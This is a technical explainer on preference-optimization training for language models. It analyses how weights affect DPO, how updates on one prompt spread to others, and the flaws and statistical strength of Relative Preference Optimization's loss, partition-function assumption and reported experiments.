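The effect of tripling the outside weight on the predicted preference fades during training. Early on, tripling raises the preference from 0.61 to 0.75, but late in training only from 0.9990 to 0.9997. Over the same period, the gap between the two margins grows from 6.3 to 11.0, approaching log(3) / β and staying there. A gap of 11 multiplies the odds between the two responses by about 59,000. The fading that Byrd and Lipton found in classifiers is therefore not good evidence that outside weights stop affecting a language model's probabilities.

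The pair with a half weight inside the sigmoid starts at the same margin as the pair with a half weight outside, but ends with a far larger margin than the unweighted pair. As training continues, the ratio of its margin to the unweighted margin approaches 2, so the effect of an inside weight persists even in relative terms.

Some datasets contain soft labels, such as the share of several annotators who preferred a response. Kim and colleagues also describe smoothing a binary label by replacing 1 with 1 − ε for a small ε. With ε = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the best margin is 29 instead of infinity. When the optimum is finite, outside weights don't change it for a pair that has its own parameters, but they can permanently change the compromise between pairs that share parameters.

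### How an update on one prompt changes another

Most prompts fall between the two extremes of sharing a margin and being fully separate. Comparing the gradients of their margins shows how much they share. A margin's gradient lists how fast the margin changes as each model parameter changes. A training step on prompt A moves the parameters along the gradient of A's margin. This step also changes prompt B's margin if the gradient of B's margin points in a similar direction, but to a first approximation it has no effect on B's margin if the two gradients are at right angles.

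For a small step at learning rate η on a set of weighted pairs, the change in the margin on some prompt x₀ is approximately

Δm(x₀) = η × β × Σ w_i × [p_i − σ(βm_i)] × k(x₀, x_i)

The sum runs over the training pairs. The bracket is the gap between the observed preference and the policy's prediction on pair i, and k is the inner product of the two gradients, which is large when they are long and point in similar directions. Even if all the explicit weights w_i equal 1, the pairs have unequal influence on x₀ because k differs between pairs. Ordinary DPO therefore already applies a form of similarity weighting, which an explicit weight multiplies.

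The earlier prompts A and B show how this affects training. Suppose their gradients have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9. At the start, the policy predicts 0.5 on both. The gap between preference and prediction is 0.25 on A and −0.10 on B. The step on A pushes B's margin up by 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 units, while B's own step pushes it down by 0.10. B's margin therefore rises at first, although it should fall. If B has three times the weight of A, its own step pushes the margin down by 0.30, and the margin falls.

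If the gradients keep these directions, training will eventually fit both preferences exactly for any positive weights, because any cosine below 1 leaves some freedom to change one margin without the other. This takes a long time, however. With equal weights, the part of the solution shared by the two prompts initially moves in proportion to 1 + 0.9, while the part that distinguishes them moves in proportion to 1 − 0.9, which is 19 times slower. If training stops after fitting the shared part but before fitting the other, the policy is close to the compromise in the shared-margin example, and the weights affect which answer it favours even though the model could fit both preferences.

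Ren and Sutherland (2024) derive this kind of influence for whole probability distributions in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They write the effect of one small training step as the learning rate times the product of three matrices. The first depends on the model's current predictions for the prompt under observation. The second, the empirical neural tangent kernel, compares the gradients for that prompt and the training example. The third is the error on the training example, and in DPO it contains the same factor that shrinks as the margin grows. An outside weight multiplies only this error, so it scales the step without changing how its effect spreads to other prompts.

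Handwritten digits illustrate the result. Training a network on an image of a 4 also raises the predicted probability of "4" on an image of a 9, because the two digits look alike and have similar gradients. The effect is small on an image that looks quite different. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) describes the method as a local version of influence functions, which trace a model's predictions back to its training examples over all of training.

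Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 language models, with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples from either the Anthropic dialogues or UltraFeedback, another preference dataset. They tracked the probability of various responses to 500 of the prompts. During supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on chosen responses alone, the models unexpectedly became more and more likely to answer a training prompt with the chosen response to a different training prompt. Chosen responses from the test set, which were not in the training data, became slightly more likely at first and then less likely. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this influence between training examples could explain some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with material from the answer to another.

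This is direct evidence that training on one prompt changes the answers to others. However, Ren and Sutherland selected the other prompt at random, so the experiment does not show whether closer prompts have more influence. It also concerns supervised fine-tuning. In their DPO experiments, rephrased versions of the chosen responses lost probability more slowly than rephrased versions of the rejected ones, although none of these rephrasings were in the training data. DPO therefore also affects similar responses, but these were responses to the same prompt.

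DPO can also affect responses that have little in common with the training pair. Ren and Sutherland found that almost every response they tracked became less likely during DPO, including the chosen ones. The lost probability went to whatever was already most likely under the model. The average log-probability of text made by picking the most likely token at each step rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. They call this the squeezing effect and attribute it to lowering the probability of a rejected response that was already improbable. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) extends the analysis to models that take both images and text, and also traces the problem to the rejected response. That response's part of the gradient can remain large after the loss has become small. A higher outside weight multiplies this part too, so giving more weight to a relevant prompt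 may strengthen the squeezing effect if the model would almost never produce the prompt's rejected response.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, make the opposite assumption: that different responses to one prompt have gradients nearly at right angles, partly because random directions in a very large space are almost always nearly at right angles. Their analysis keeps the prompt fixed, so it does not test influence between prompts. If the assumption also held between prompts, each prompt would behave almost as if it had its own parameters, and the invariance result would be a good approximation. But the handwritten digits and the rephrased responses show that one trained model's gradients on related texts are not random directions.

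Measuring gradient similarity directly takes a lot of computation, because each gradient has one entry for every model parameter and a response contains many tokens. Ren and Sutherland therefore estimated a lower bound for their language models. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which deals with models that refuse harmless requests, uses the same decomposition to measure influence between prompts, but only for the first token of the response. This may suit refusals, which often begin in a recognisable way, but it would miss a difference between two long answers that first appears in the third sentence.

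Prompts with similar embeddings may not have similar gradients. Ren and Sutherland found that training on one ChatGPT response strongly affected other ChatGPT responses, however different their meanings. The model also usually assigned a higher probability to rephrased responses that kept the original format but changed the meaning than to those that kept the meaning but changed the format. Both results concern responses in supervised fine-tuning. If they also hold for prompts in DPO, two requests for a numbered list could influence each other more than two differently worded questions about boiling eggs. A developer could check this by taking one DPO step on a prompt, recording the change in margin on many others, and comparing those changes with the embedding distances.

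## How Relative Preference Optimization compares answers to different prompts

Relative Preference Optimization (RPO) keeps DPO's same-prompt comparisons and also compares each chosen response with the rejected responses to other prompts, giving more weight to comparisons whose prompts are more similar. Yin and colleagues took the idea from human learning, in which people often compare a success with failures at related tasks. They also wanted a method that could use unpaired chosen and rejected responses.

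### From a batch of prompts to a loss

RPO compares prompts that one GPU processes together. In the main experiments there are eight of these, each with one chosen and one rejected response. A training step works as follows:

1. A text encoder turns each prompt into an embedding, and the program computes the cosine distance d_ij between every two prompts i and j.
2. The program computes the log-ratio of each response under its own prompt. Call this a_i for the chosen response to prompt i and b_j for the rejected response to prompt j.
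3. The program subtracts every b_j from every a_i. The resulting margins, m_ij = a_i − b_j, form a matrix with 64 entries. The eight on the diagonal are the ordinary DPO margins, and the other 56 compare responses to different prompts.
4. A softmax turns each row of distances into weights that add up to 1.
5. The program multiplies each margin by its weight and by β, applies the log-sigmoid, and averages over the whole matrix.

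In symbols, with M chosen responses and N rejected ones,

w_ij = exp(−d_ij / τ) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik / τ)

loss = −(1 / MN) × Σ_i Σ_j log σ(β × w_ij × m_ij)

Suppose that τ is 0.5 and that any two different prompts in the batch of eight are at distance 0.9, meaning they have little in common. A same-prompt pair has distance 0 and gets exp(0) = 1 before the row is normalised. Each of the other seven pairs in the row gets exp(−1.8) = 0.165. The row adds up to 2.157, so the same-prompt pair has a weight of 1 / 2.157 = 0.464 and each cross-prompt pair has a weight of 0.077. Together, the seven cross-prompt pairs have a weight of 0.536, more than half of the row's total.

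These figures follow the paper's code. The formula in its main text uses "cos" in place of the distance, which would give the same-prompt pair a weight of 0.023 and each pair of nearly unrelated prompts a weight of 0.140.

The softmax also makes the weights depend on batch size. If one matrix held 64 prompts, all at distance 0.9 from each other, the same-prompt weight would fall from 0.464 to 0.088. Keeping it at 0.464 would require lowering τ to about 0.23. Yin and colleagues propose collecting prompts from several GPUs to build a larger matrix, but a value of τ that works well for one batch size may be a poor choice for another.

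### Paired, unpaired, uniform and diagonal variants

The procedure above is the paired variant, in which every prompt in the batch has both a chosen and a rejected response. A training step with 64 preference pairs spread over eight GPUs contains 512 comparisons, and annotators judged 64 of them.

For the unpaired variant, Yin and colleagues split each preference pair into two examples, the prompt with its chosen response and the same prompt with its rejected response. They shuffled the data and drew equal numbers of chosen and rejected examples. With 170,000 dialogues and eight rejected responses on a GPU, the chance that a chosen response is compared with the rejected response from its own pair is about 1 in 21,000, so almost every comparison is between different prompts. The matrix can also be rectangular, with unequal numbers of chosen and rejected responses.

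A drawback of the softmax is that each row must add up to 1 even when no prompt in the batch is close. If a row has eight rejected responses, each gets a weight of 0.125 whether their prompts are all at distance 0.9 or all at distance 0.1, because the weights depend only on how the distances in a row compare with each other. In the paired variant, each row includes a same-prompt pair at distance 0, so distant prompts lose weight relative to that pair.

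Yin and colleagues also tried two sets of weights that need no embeddings. Uniform weighting gives every comparison in a row the weight 1/N, which is 0.125 in a batch of eight. Diagonal weighting gives the same-prompt pair a chosen weight α and divides the remaining 1 − α equally among the others. With α = 0.8, the value they tested, each of the other seven pairs gets 0.029. Diagonal weighting requires paired data, because an unpaired matrix has no same-prompt diagonal.

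When the code in the paper's appendix receives no embeddings, it gives every comparison a weight of 1 instead of 1/N, so reproducing the uniform variant requires setting the weights by hand. Because the weight is inside the sigmoid, the larger weight changes the effective β rather than just rescaling the loss. With a batch of eight, it multiplies the effective β of every comparison by eight.

### The photosynthesis example

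Yin and colleagues illustrate RPO with two prompts, "Explain the concept of photosynthesis" and "Describe the importance of sunlight in plant growth". They argue that because the prompts are related, a response people rejected for the sunlight prompt is also less suitable for the photosynthesis prompt. In their account, RPO penalises the rejected responses to both prompts while rewarding the chosen explanation of photosynthesis.

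The loss does not implement this idea. The rejected sunlight response enters it only through b₂, the log of the ratio between the response's probability given the sunlight prompt under the model being trained and the same probability under the reference model. Penalising the response as an answer about photosynthesis would require its probability given the photosynthesis prompt, which RPO never computes. RPO instead lowers the response's probability given the sunlight prompt, as DPO does when it trains on the sunlight pair.

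Training may still make the response less likely after the photosynthesis prompt through shared parameters, but this indirect influence also occurs in DPO.

The idea would also sometimes be wrong. Suppose annotators rejected a response to the sunlight prompt because it described the chemistry of photosynthesis and hardly mentioned growth. That response might be a good answer to the other prompt, in which case penalising it there would be a mistake.

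The amount of computation also shows how little the loss uses the other prompts. For eight preference pairs, DPO and RPO both compute 16 log-ratios. RPO's only additional work is to embed the prompts and fill in the matrix. It does not score each rejected response under the seven other prompts, which would require 56 more log-ratios.

### The coefficients of the gradient

Since RPO uses the same log-ratios as DPO, its gradient contains the same response gradients. Only their coefficients differ. Differentiating the loss gives

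gradient = −(β / MN) × [Σ_i A_i × ∇log π(chosen i) − Σ_j B_j × ∇log π(rejected j)]

where π(chosen i) and π(rejected j) are the policy's probabilities for the two responses, each under its own prompt, and

A_i = Σ_j w_ij × σ(−β × w_ij × m_ij)

B_j = Σ_i w_ij × σ(−β × w_ij × m_ij)

A_i sets how strongly a training step pushes up the probability of the chosen response to prompt i, and B_j sets how strongly it pushes down the probability of the rejected response to prompt j. In DPO, both responses in a pair have the same coefficient, σ(−β × margin). In RPO, the two coefficients can differ because A_i is a row sum of the matrix and B_j is a column sum.

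At the first step, the policy equals the reference model, so every margin is 0 and every sigmoid is 0.5. A_i is then half the sum of row i. Every row sums to 1, so the coefficient is 0.5 for every chosen response regardless of the distances, as in DPO. RPO divides by MN where DPO divides by M, but this common factor matters little with RMSprop, the optimiser Yin and colleagues used, because it divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size.

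The columns do not have to add up to 1, so the distances can affect the first step, but only through the rejected responses. Suppose one prompt in a batch of eight is at distance 0.3 from each of the others, and the others are at distance 0.5 from each other. With τ at 0.5, the rejected response to the central prompt has a coefficient of 0.61, and the other rejected responses have 0.48. RPO therefore pushes hardest against the rejected responses to prompts that resemble many others in the batch. In a dataset dominated by one topic, those prompts will tend to be on that topic. If all the distances between different prompts are equal, every column also adds up to 1, and RPO's first step has the same direction as DPO's.

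The two methods differ more as the margins grow. In the batch with all distances at 0.9, suppose every margin, including the cross-prompt ones, has reached 20. With β at 0.1, DPO's coefficient is σ(−2) = 0.119. In RPO, the same-prompt comparison contributes 0.464 × σ(−0.927) = 0.131, and each cross-prompt comparison contributes 0.077 × σ(−0.153) = 0.035. The seven cross-prompt comparisons add 0.248, for a total of 0.379, more than three times DPO's coefficient.

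| Weights in a batch of eight | Same-prompt weight | Each cross-prompt weight | Coefficient at margin 0 | Coefficient at margin 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | none | 0.5 | 0.119 |
| RPO, diagonal, α = 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.029 | 0.5 | 0.232 |
| RPO, embeddings | 0.464 | 0.077 | 0.5 | 0.379 |
| RPO, uniform | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.438 |

The coefficient falls more slowly when a method spreads its weights more evenly, because small inside weights slow the normal decline. The share from cross-prompt comparisons also rises during training, from 54% at the first step to 65% when all the margins are 20. It would be 84% if all the margins reached 50.

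A weight inside the sigmoid acts as a smaller β for that comparison, so RPO at β = 0.1 trains its same-prompt pairs at an effective β of 0.046 and its cross-prompt pairs at 0.008. At a margin of 20, DPO would need a β of about 0.025 to match RPO's coefficient of 0.379. This complicates any test of RPO against DPO at the same β, because an advantage for RPO could come partly from a lower effective β rather than from prompt similarity. Yin and colleagues ran both methods at β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, but testing this explanation requires DPO runs below 0.1.

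RPO also compares the levels of log-ratios across prompts, an effect that no single β can reproduce in DPO, which uses only the gap between the two log-ratios for each prompt. For example, the two egg questions, at distance 0.04, could form a batch of two. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses have log-ratios of −10 and −30 on the first question, and 10 and −10 on the second. Both margins are 20, so DPO gives all four responses the coefficient 0.119. But the chosen response to the first question has the same log-ratio as the rejected response to the second, and RPO pushes these two apart. With τ at 0.5, it gives each of them a coefficient of 0.376 and each of the other two 0.197.

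RPO therefore tends to bring the log-ratios of close prompts to similar levels. This would help if the levels differed only by accident of training, but would be harmful if they ought to differ, which depends on the partition function Z(x).

### Comparisons without a label

An annotator who marks a response as chosen has judged it only against one alternative for the same prompt. RPO also treats that response as better than the rejected responses to other prompts, but no annotator made these off-diagonal comparisons.

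Suppose the two responses to "How long should I boil an egg?" are both good, with rewards of 2 and 1.5, while the two responses to "Minutes needed for a firm yolk" are both poor, with rewards of 0.2 and 0. RPO compares the chosen response with reward 0.2 to the rejected response with reward 1.5. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model across prompts, they would prefer the chosen response only 21% of the time, so the label is probably wrong. RPO still trains on this comparison as though the label were certain, and because the two questions are close (distance 0.04), it gives the comparison 92% of the weight of a same-prompt comparison.

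How often it is wrong to label the preferred response to one prompt as better than the rejected response to another depends on the data. In a favourable case, the responses to every prompt have the same distribution of quality and annotators always pick the better one. With two responses to each of two prompts, the label is then wrong only if both responses to the first prompt are worse than both responses to the second. This is one of six equally likely ways for the first prompt's responses to occupy two of the four ranks, so the label is right five times out of six.

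Relative Preference Optimization assumes that a chosen response to one prompt is better than a rejected response to another. This is accurate enough to be useful, but it can be wrong because annotators make mistakes and some prompts are much harder for a model than others. The assumption would be more reliable if every chosen response came from a strong model and every rejected response from a weak one, and less reliable if the developer had removed the poor responses from some topics but not from others. Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) avoided it in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* by asking annotators to judge responses to different prompts directly.

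### Why Z(x) no longer cancels

A second problem remains even if every constructed label is right. The difference in reward between a chosen response to prompt i and a rejected response to prompt j includes the partition functions of both prompts:

r(x_i, chosen i) − r(x_j, rejected j) = β × m_ij + β × [log Z(x_i) − log Z(x_j)]

RPO trains on the first term and leaves out the second, on the assumption that Z(x) is constant. Yin and colleagues list this assumption among the method's limitations.

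The same difficulty occurs in models that take images as well as text. Some training methods for these models pair one response with an original image and an altered one, and teach the model to give the response a higher probability with the original. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, point out that the two images give different partition functions. A loss that ignores these partition functions no longer matches the objective DPO starts from.

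We cannot learn the missing term from more same-prompt labels. In the earlier example with β = 1, one prompt has responses with rewards 1 and 0, and another has two responses with reward 1. The better response to the first prompt has a log-ratio of 0.380, and both responses to the second have log-ratios of 0. If we add 5 to both rewards on the second prompt, the same-prompt labels, the best policy and all the log-ratios stay the same, but log Z on that prompt rises from 1 to 6.

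| Rewards on the second prompt | Preference for the first prompt's better response | Prediction from log-ratios alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 6 and 6 | 0.007 | 0.59 |

Labels that compare answers to the same prompt fit both rows equally well, so collecting more of them cannot show which row is correct. That would require comparing answers across prompts or scoring them on a common scale.

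The loss can be interpreted more favourably, as comparing a normalised reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any class of reward functions that differ only by a prompt-dependent amount includes one that equals β times the log-ratio of some policy, and for that function log Z is 0 on every prompt. This reward measures how strongly the best policy favours a response relative to the reference model. On this interpretation, omitting Z is a choice of scale rather than an error. The choice still needs justification, because people who compare answers to different prompts may use another scale, and RPO has no labels that could reveal it.

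The normalised reward also depends on how well the reference model already answers the prompt. If the reference model almost always gives an excellent answer, the best policy can barely raise that answer's probability, so the answer's log-ratio will be close to 0. The best policy can raise the probability of a good answer much more on a prompt that the reference model usually gets wrong. RPO therefore gives a chosen response to the first prompt a lower reward than one to the second, even if both are excellent.

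### Do close prompts and small weights solve the problem?

Yin and colleagues give two reasons for ignoring the difference in the partition function, Z, between prompts. Similar prompts should have nearly equal values of Z. If the prompts are different enough for Z to differ, the comparison gets a small weight, which should reduce the effect of the omission.

The first reason holds under certain conditions. Suppose the reward is smooth, so that moving a response from one prompt to the other changes its reward by at most L × d, and the reference model gives every response the same probability on both prompts. Then log Z can differ by at most L × d / β. With L = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 0.4 for the two egg questions at distance 0.04, which is small compared with the margin of 11 that corresponds to a 75% preference. The limit rises to 9 at distance 0.9, and to 4 for the egg questions if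 the reward is rougher, with L = 10.

The condition on the reference model is unlikely to hold exactly. Suppose two prompts are paraphrases with the same two possible answers, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0. The reference model gives the good answer with probability 0.9 on one wording and 0.1 on the other. At β = 0.1, log Z is 9.9 on the first wording and 7.7 on the second, a gap of 2.2 that comes entirely from the difference in those probabilities. Yin and colleagues did not measure Z, so the typical size of these gaps is unknown.

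The second reason is weaker. With the missing term restored, the score inside the sigmoid is

β × w_ij × [m_ij + log Z(x_i) − log Z(x_j)]

The weight multiplies both the margin and the correction, so a small weight doesn't make the correction smaller relative to the margin. Suppose the margin is 20 and the difference in log Z is −30. The score should then be negative, but RPO computes a positive one at any positive weight. If annotators did supply a preference probability for the comparison, ignoring Z would shift the best margin by the difference in log Z, whatever the weight.

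A small weight does limit the strength of the push. With a weight of 1 and β at 0.1, the comparison in this example has a coefficient of 0.119 without the correction and 0.731 with it. With a weight of 0.077, the coefficients are 0.035 and 0.040. The sigmoid is almost flat at such small scores, so neither Z nor the margin makes much difference to the step. The comparison pushes one response up and the other down by a nearly constant amount, whether or not the policy already orders them correctly. These pushes accumulate, and in the batch of eight, the seven distant comparisons together account for more of the chosen response's coefficient than its own pair does.

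The two omissions also interact. In the example, the margin of 20 and the difference of −30 in log Z imply that the chosen response has a reward 1 lower than the rejected one, but RPO still labels it the winner. Restoring Z while keeping this label would raise the coefficient from 0.119 to 0.731 at full weight, so training would push harder in the wrong direction. Correcting Z therefore helps only if the label is also reliable.

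The egg questions from the two-prompt batch show how an incorrect Z can affect close prompts. The chosen and rejected responses had log-ratios of −10 and −30 on the first question, and 10 and −10 on the second. If log Z is 20 higher on the first question, the two chosen responses have equal rewards and so do the two rejected ones, so the reward formula requires this difference in log-ratios. RPO would still push the model to remove it. Such a large difference in Z is less likely between close prompts, but if there is one, RPO gives the mistaken comparison a large weight because the prompts are close.

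The correction in the RPO paper's appendix contains an error. It multiplies the policy's probability by e^Z(x) inside the logarithm, which adds β × w × [Z(x_i) − Z(x_j)] to the score. The reward formula contains β × log Z(x), so the multiplier should be Z(x), and the added term should use log Z. For the two paraphrases above, Z is about 19,800 for one wording and 2,200 for the other, so the logarithms differ by 2.2, but the appendix's formula uses a difference of about 17,600. The error does not affect Yin and colleagues' experiments, because the RPO loss drops the term. Their argument about weights also still holds, because the weight multiplies the correction in either form. However, anyone who added the term to the loss as printed would train on meaningless scores.

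### Learning Z(x) or making it cancel

Yin and colleagues suggest that future versions could estimate Z(x) with a neural network. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, do something similar for data in which each prompt has a single response and a numerical reward. With one response there is no subtraction, so Z cannot cancel. They define a value V(x) = β × log Z(x) and train a second network to predict it, using the loss

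½ × [r(x, y) − V(x) − β × log-ratio]²

If the data cover the responses that the reference model can produce, this loss has a single optimum, at which both the policy and V are correct. Richemond and colleagues also show that an error in V can distort the policy's log-probabilities by at most an amount proportional to the error divided by β. For the same error, this limit is ten times as large at β = 0.1 as at β = 1.

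One of their experiments tests whether V can safely be treated as constant. They trained T5 language models with 770 million parameters on UltraFeedback and used PaLM 2 to compare the responses. The trained model beat its starting point 76.6% of the time when V could vary within a batch, and 72.1% of the time when the whole batch shared one value. In a direct comparison, the model with varying values won 54.9% of the time. This supports the concern about RPO's constant Z, but only indirectly, because the loss and data are different. The result also depended on using separate networks for the policy and the value. When one network handled both, the win rate was 55.5% with a varying V and 57.6% with a shared one.

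RPO could not simply adopt this solution. The numerical rewards in Richemond and colleagues' data determine V because they put answers to different prompts on one scale, which preference labels within prompts do not do. A network for Z trained on RPO's matrix would have to learn from the constructed comparisons, so it would fit whatever values made their labels easiest to satisfy.

The other solution is to score both responses under the same prompt. Liu and colleagues do this for images. They take an image, find a similar one, and obtain a good response to the same question about each. They then train the model to prefer each image's own response over the other image's response. Each comparison has one input, so Z cancels exactly. The method improved results on five hallucination tests, but it also added other terms to the loss, so the gain can't be attributed to the treatment of Z alone.

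*IOPO* (2024) applies a related idea to text. It uses two instructions whose constraints, such as a required length or format, differ slightly but call for clearly different responses. Training favours the combination in which each response is paired with its own instruction over the one in which the responses are swapped. If the reward of a combination is the sum of its two rewards, log Z for each instruction appears once on each side of the comparison and cancels.

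These methods compute the probability of one prompt's response given another prompt, which is the quantity needed in the photosynthesis example. They also need a different kind of closeness from RPO, because the prompts should be similar but their answers should not be interchangeable. "Suggest a birthday cake with nuts" and "Suggest a birthday cake without nuts" meet this requirement, since exchanging the answers is clearly wrong. Two paraphrases of the egg question don't, because a good answer to either is also a good answer to the other, so neither arrangement should be preferred. RPO gives both pairs its largest cross-prompt weights if the encoder places the prompts in each pair equally close together.

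## Whether similarity weights improved language models in tests

In 2024, Yin and colleagues reported that RPO with similarity weights beat DPO in all but one of their comparisons on paired data. The exception was a run with only two prompts on each GPU. In their central experiment, the gain was about 6 percentage points. The experiments are fair evidence that RPO produced better models than DPO at the same settings, but much weaker evidence that prompt similarity was the reason, because the weights also changed other aspects of training.

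### The 2024 experiments

The tests used three open language models from 2023: Meta's LLaMA2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B. All three are small and old by the standards of 2026. Each model was first trained to imitate the preferred responses in a dataset, then trained on the preference data for one pass. The two datasets were the Anthropic dialogues and an OpenAI collection of forum posts with competing summaries.

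GPT-4 then judged 256 answers from each model the same way as in the encoder tests. A win rate of 50% means that GPT-4 favoured the model's answer as often as the human-preferred one.

The central experiment trained Mistral-7B on the dialogues with each set of weights.

| Method | Wins out of 256 | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 185 | 72.26 |
| RPO, uniform weights | 175 | 68.36 |
| RPO, diagonal weights, α = 0.8 | 179 | 69.92 |
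| RPO, similarity weights, unpaired data | 192 | 75.00 |
| RPO, similarity weights, paired data | 201 | 78.52 |

The two variants with embeddings did better than DPO, and the other two did worse. Yin and colleagues concluded that comparisons between prompts help only when the prompts are related.

They also compared RPO with several other methods. The most relevant is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single responses labelled good or bad and so, like unpaired RPO, needs no preference pairs. The table shows win rates as percentages.

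| Test | DPO | KTO | RPO, unpaired | RPO, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues, LLaMA2-7B | 63.67 | 67.78 | 61.33 | 68.75 |
| Dialogues, LLaMA2-13B | 63.28 | 71.48 | 70.31 | 72.66 |
| Dialogues, Mistral-7B | 72.26 | 61.13 | 75.00 | 78.52 |
| Summaries, Mistral-7B | 48.83 | 39.45 | 50.39 | 50.00 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, Mistral-7B | 30.84 | 15.06 | 31.24 | 38.88 |

The AlpacaEval result is the most impressive because the model had trained only on the dialogues, while the test covers general instructions. Paired RPO scored 8 percentage points higher than DPO on this test, a difference of about 65 of the 805 instructions. On summaries, it won only 3 more comparisons than DPO out of 256, so the benefit did not extend to every task.

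Unpaired RPO did about as well as DPO overall, ahead on four tests and behind on one, which makes it useful to developers who have no preference pairs. But KTO, which also needs no pairs, beat unpaired RPO on both LLaMA2 models.

The shared β setting of 0.1 probably suited KTO badly with Mistral-7B, which would exaggerate RPO's lead over it. KTO scored almost 7 points lower on the dialogues with Mistral-7B than with LLaMA2-7B, while every other method scored higher. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 increased KTO's score with Mistral-7B from 61.13% to 65.23%.

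### How much of the gain could be chance

With 256 comparisons, a win rate near 75% has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points. If the DPO and RPO results came from independent samples, the difference between them would have a standard error of

√[(0.7227 × 0.2773 + 0.7852 × 0.2148) / 256] = 0.038

The gain of 6.25 points is therefore about 1.6 standard errors, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 10% of the time. The gain over uniform weights is 10.2 points, or 2.6 standard errors. The advantage of unpaired RPO over DPO is only 0.7 standard errors.

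The samples were probably not independent, since all the models answered prompts from the same test set. When two models answer the same prompts, the standard error of the gain depends on how often the judge's verdicts on them differ. Independent results at these win rates would differ on about 95 of the 256 prompts. If the verdicts differed on only 60, with RPO winning 38 of those and DPO 22, the gain would still be 16 wins, but it would be 2.1 standard errors. Shared prompts therefore probably make the evidence for RPO stronger than the simple calculation suggests, but working out how much stronger would require the verdicts on each prompt, which Yin and colleagues did not publish.

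Testing several variants makes the best result more likely to owe something to luck. Five methods allow ten pairwise comparisons, so keeping the overall risk of a false positive at 5% would require a gap of about 2.8 standard errors between any two methods. Even the gap between similarity and uniform weights falls slightly short of that, though it would comfortably meet the 5% standard if it were the only comparison planned in advance.

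The LLaMA2-7B result also benefited from selection. Yin and colleagues tried nine combinations of encoder and temperature on that model and used the best result, 68.75%, in the comparison with other methods, while DPO had a single result. All nine beat DPO's 63.67%, but they averaged 66.9%, a gain of 3.3 points rather than 5.1.

Another sign that luck contributed comes from repeating the central test with more random output. The sampling temperature was 0 in the main tests.

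| Sampling temperature | DPO | RPO, paired | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.26 | 78.52 | 6.3 |
| 0.3 | 70.70 | 72.48 | 1.8 |
| 0.7 | 72.65 | 75.39 | 2.7 |

The average gain is 3.6 points, so the headline figure may overstate the advantage on dialogues. But the results as a whole are unlikely to be due to chance. Across the dialogue tests on the three models, RPO had 53 more wins than DPO in 768 comparisons, a difference of about 3 standard errors. The AlpacaEval gain is about 3.4 standard errors if each instruction counts as a win or a loss.

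These calculations account only for randomness in the test. Training is random too, since the order of the data affects the final model, and Yin and colleagues do not report repeated runs with different random seeds. If two DPO runs typically differ by 3 points, a 6-point gap between one DPO run and one RPO run is much weaker evidence of a difference between the methods than it appears.

### The effect of a smaller beta

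RPO's inside weights act like a smaller β. In the earlier example of eight unrelated prompts, same-prompt pairs train at an effective β of 0.046 instead of 0.1. Yin and colleagues didn't test DPO with β below 0.1, but their results at higher values give some idea of how much changing β matters.

| β | DPO | KTO | RPO, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72.26 | 61.13 | 78.52 |
| 0.5 | 64.85 | 65.23 | 68.36 |
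| 0.8 | 58.59 | 63.28 | 63.67 |

RPO came first at all three values of β. But DPO improved each time β fell, so it might have improved further at 0.05, which was below the range tested.

By a rough calculation, a smaller effective β could account for all of RPO's advantage over DPO at β = 0.5 and β = 0.8. With the same example weights, RPO at β = 0.5 has an effective β of 0.232 on same-prompt pairs. A straight line between DPO's results at 0.1 and 0.5, with β on a logarithmic scale, predicts a score of 68.4% for DPO at 0.232, and RPO scored 68.36%. At β = 0.8, RPO's effective β is 0.371, for which the line predicts 66.2%, and RPO scored 63.67%.

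At β = 0.1, there is no DPO result on the other side to interpolate towards. Extending the same line down to 0.046 gives 75.8%, about one standard error below RPO's result, but this is a guess and would be wrong if DPO stopped improving somewhere below 0.1. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) tested β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 on school maths problems and chose 0.1. This shows that a lower β is not always better, but a maths result from another model is weak evidence about dialogues with Mistral-7B.

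The results for uniform and diagonal weights count against this explanation, if slower saturation is all that matters and more of it is always better. Uniform weights are smaller than the similarity weight on a same-prompt pair, so they keep the signal strong for even longer, but they gave the worst result. Diagonal weights keep it strong for longer than DPO but not as long as similarity weights. They scored below both, and similarity weights scored best.

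This counts against the simplest version of the explanation but leaves two possibilities open. The best effective β may lie between DPO's value and the 0.0125 that uniform weights produce in a batch of eight. It is also unclear how the uniform run was set up. If Yin and colleagues used their published code unchanged, every weight was 1 instead of 1/N. In that case the uniform run saturated as quickly as DPO and is not evidence against the explanation.

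### Batch size and answer length

Yin and colleagues also varied the number of prompts on each GPU.

| Prompts per GPU | RPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 71.48 |
| 4 | 74.60 |
| 6 | 74.61 |
| 8 | 78.52 |

They attribute the rise to the larger matrix, in which each chosen response is compared with more rejected responses. The results for the smallest and largest batches differ by 1.8 standard errors, so the trend is plausible but not certain.

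A larger matrix also has smaller weights. If unrelated prompts are at distance 0.9 and τ is 0.5, the same-prompt weight is 0.86 in a batch of two prompts and 0.46 in a batch of eight. RPO with two prompts is therefore close to DPO, and its win rate was within a point of DPO's. Increasing the batch to eight prompts both adds comparisons and lowers the effective β.

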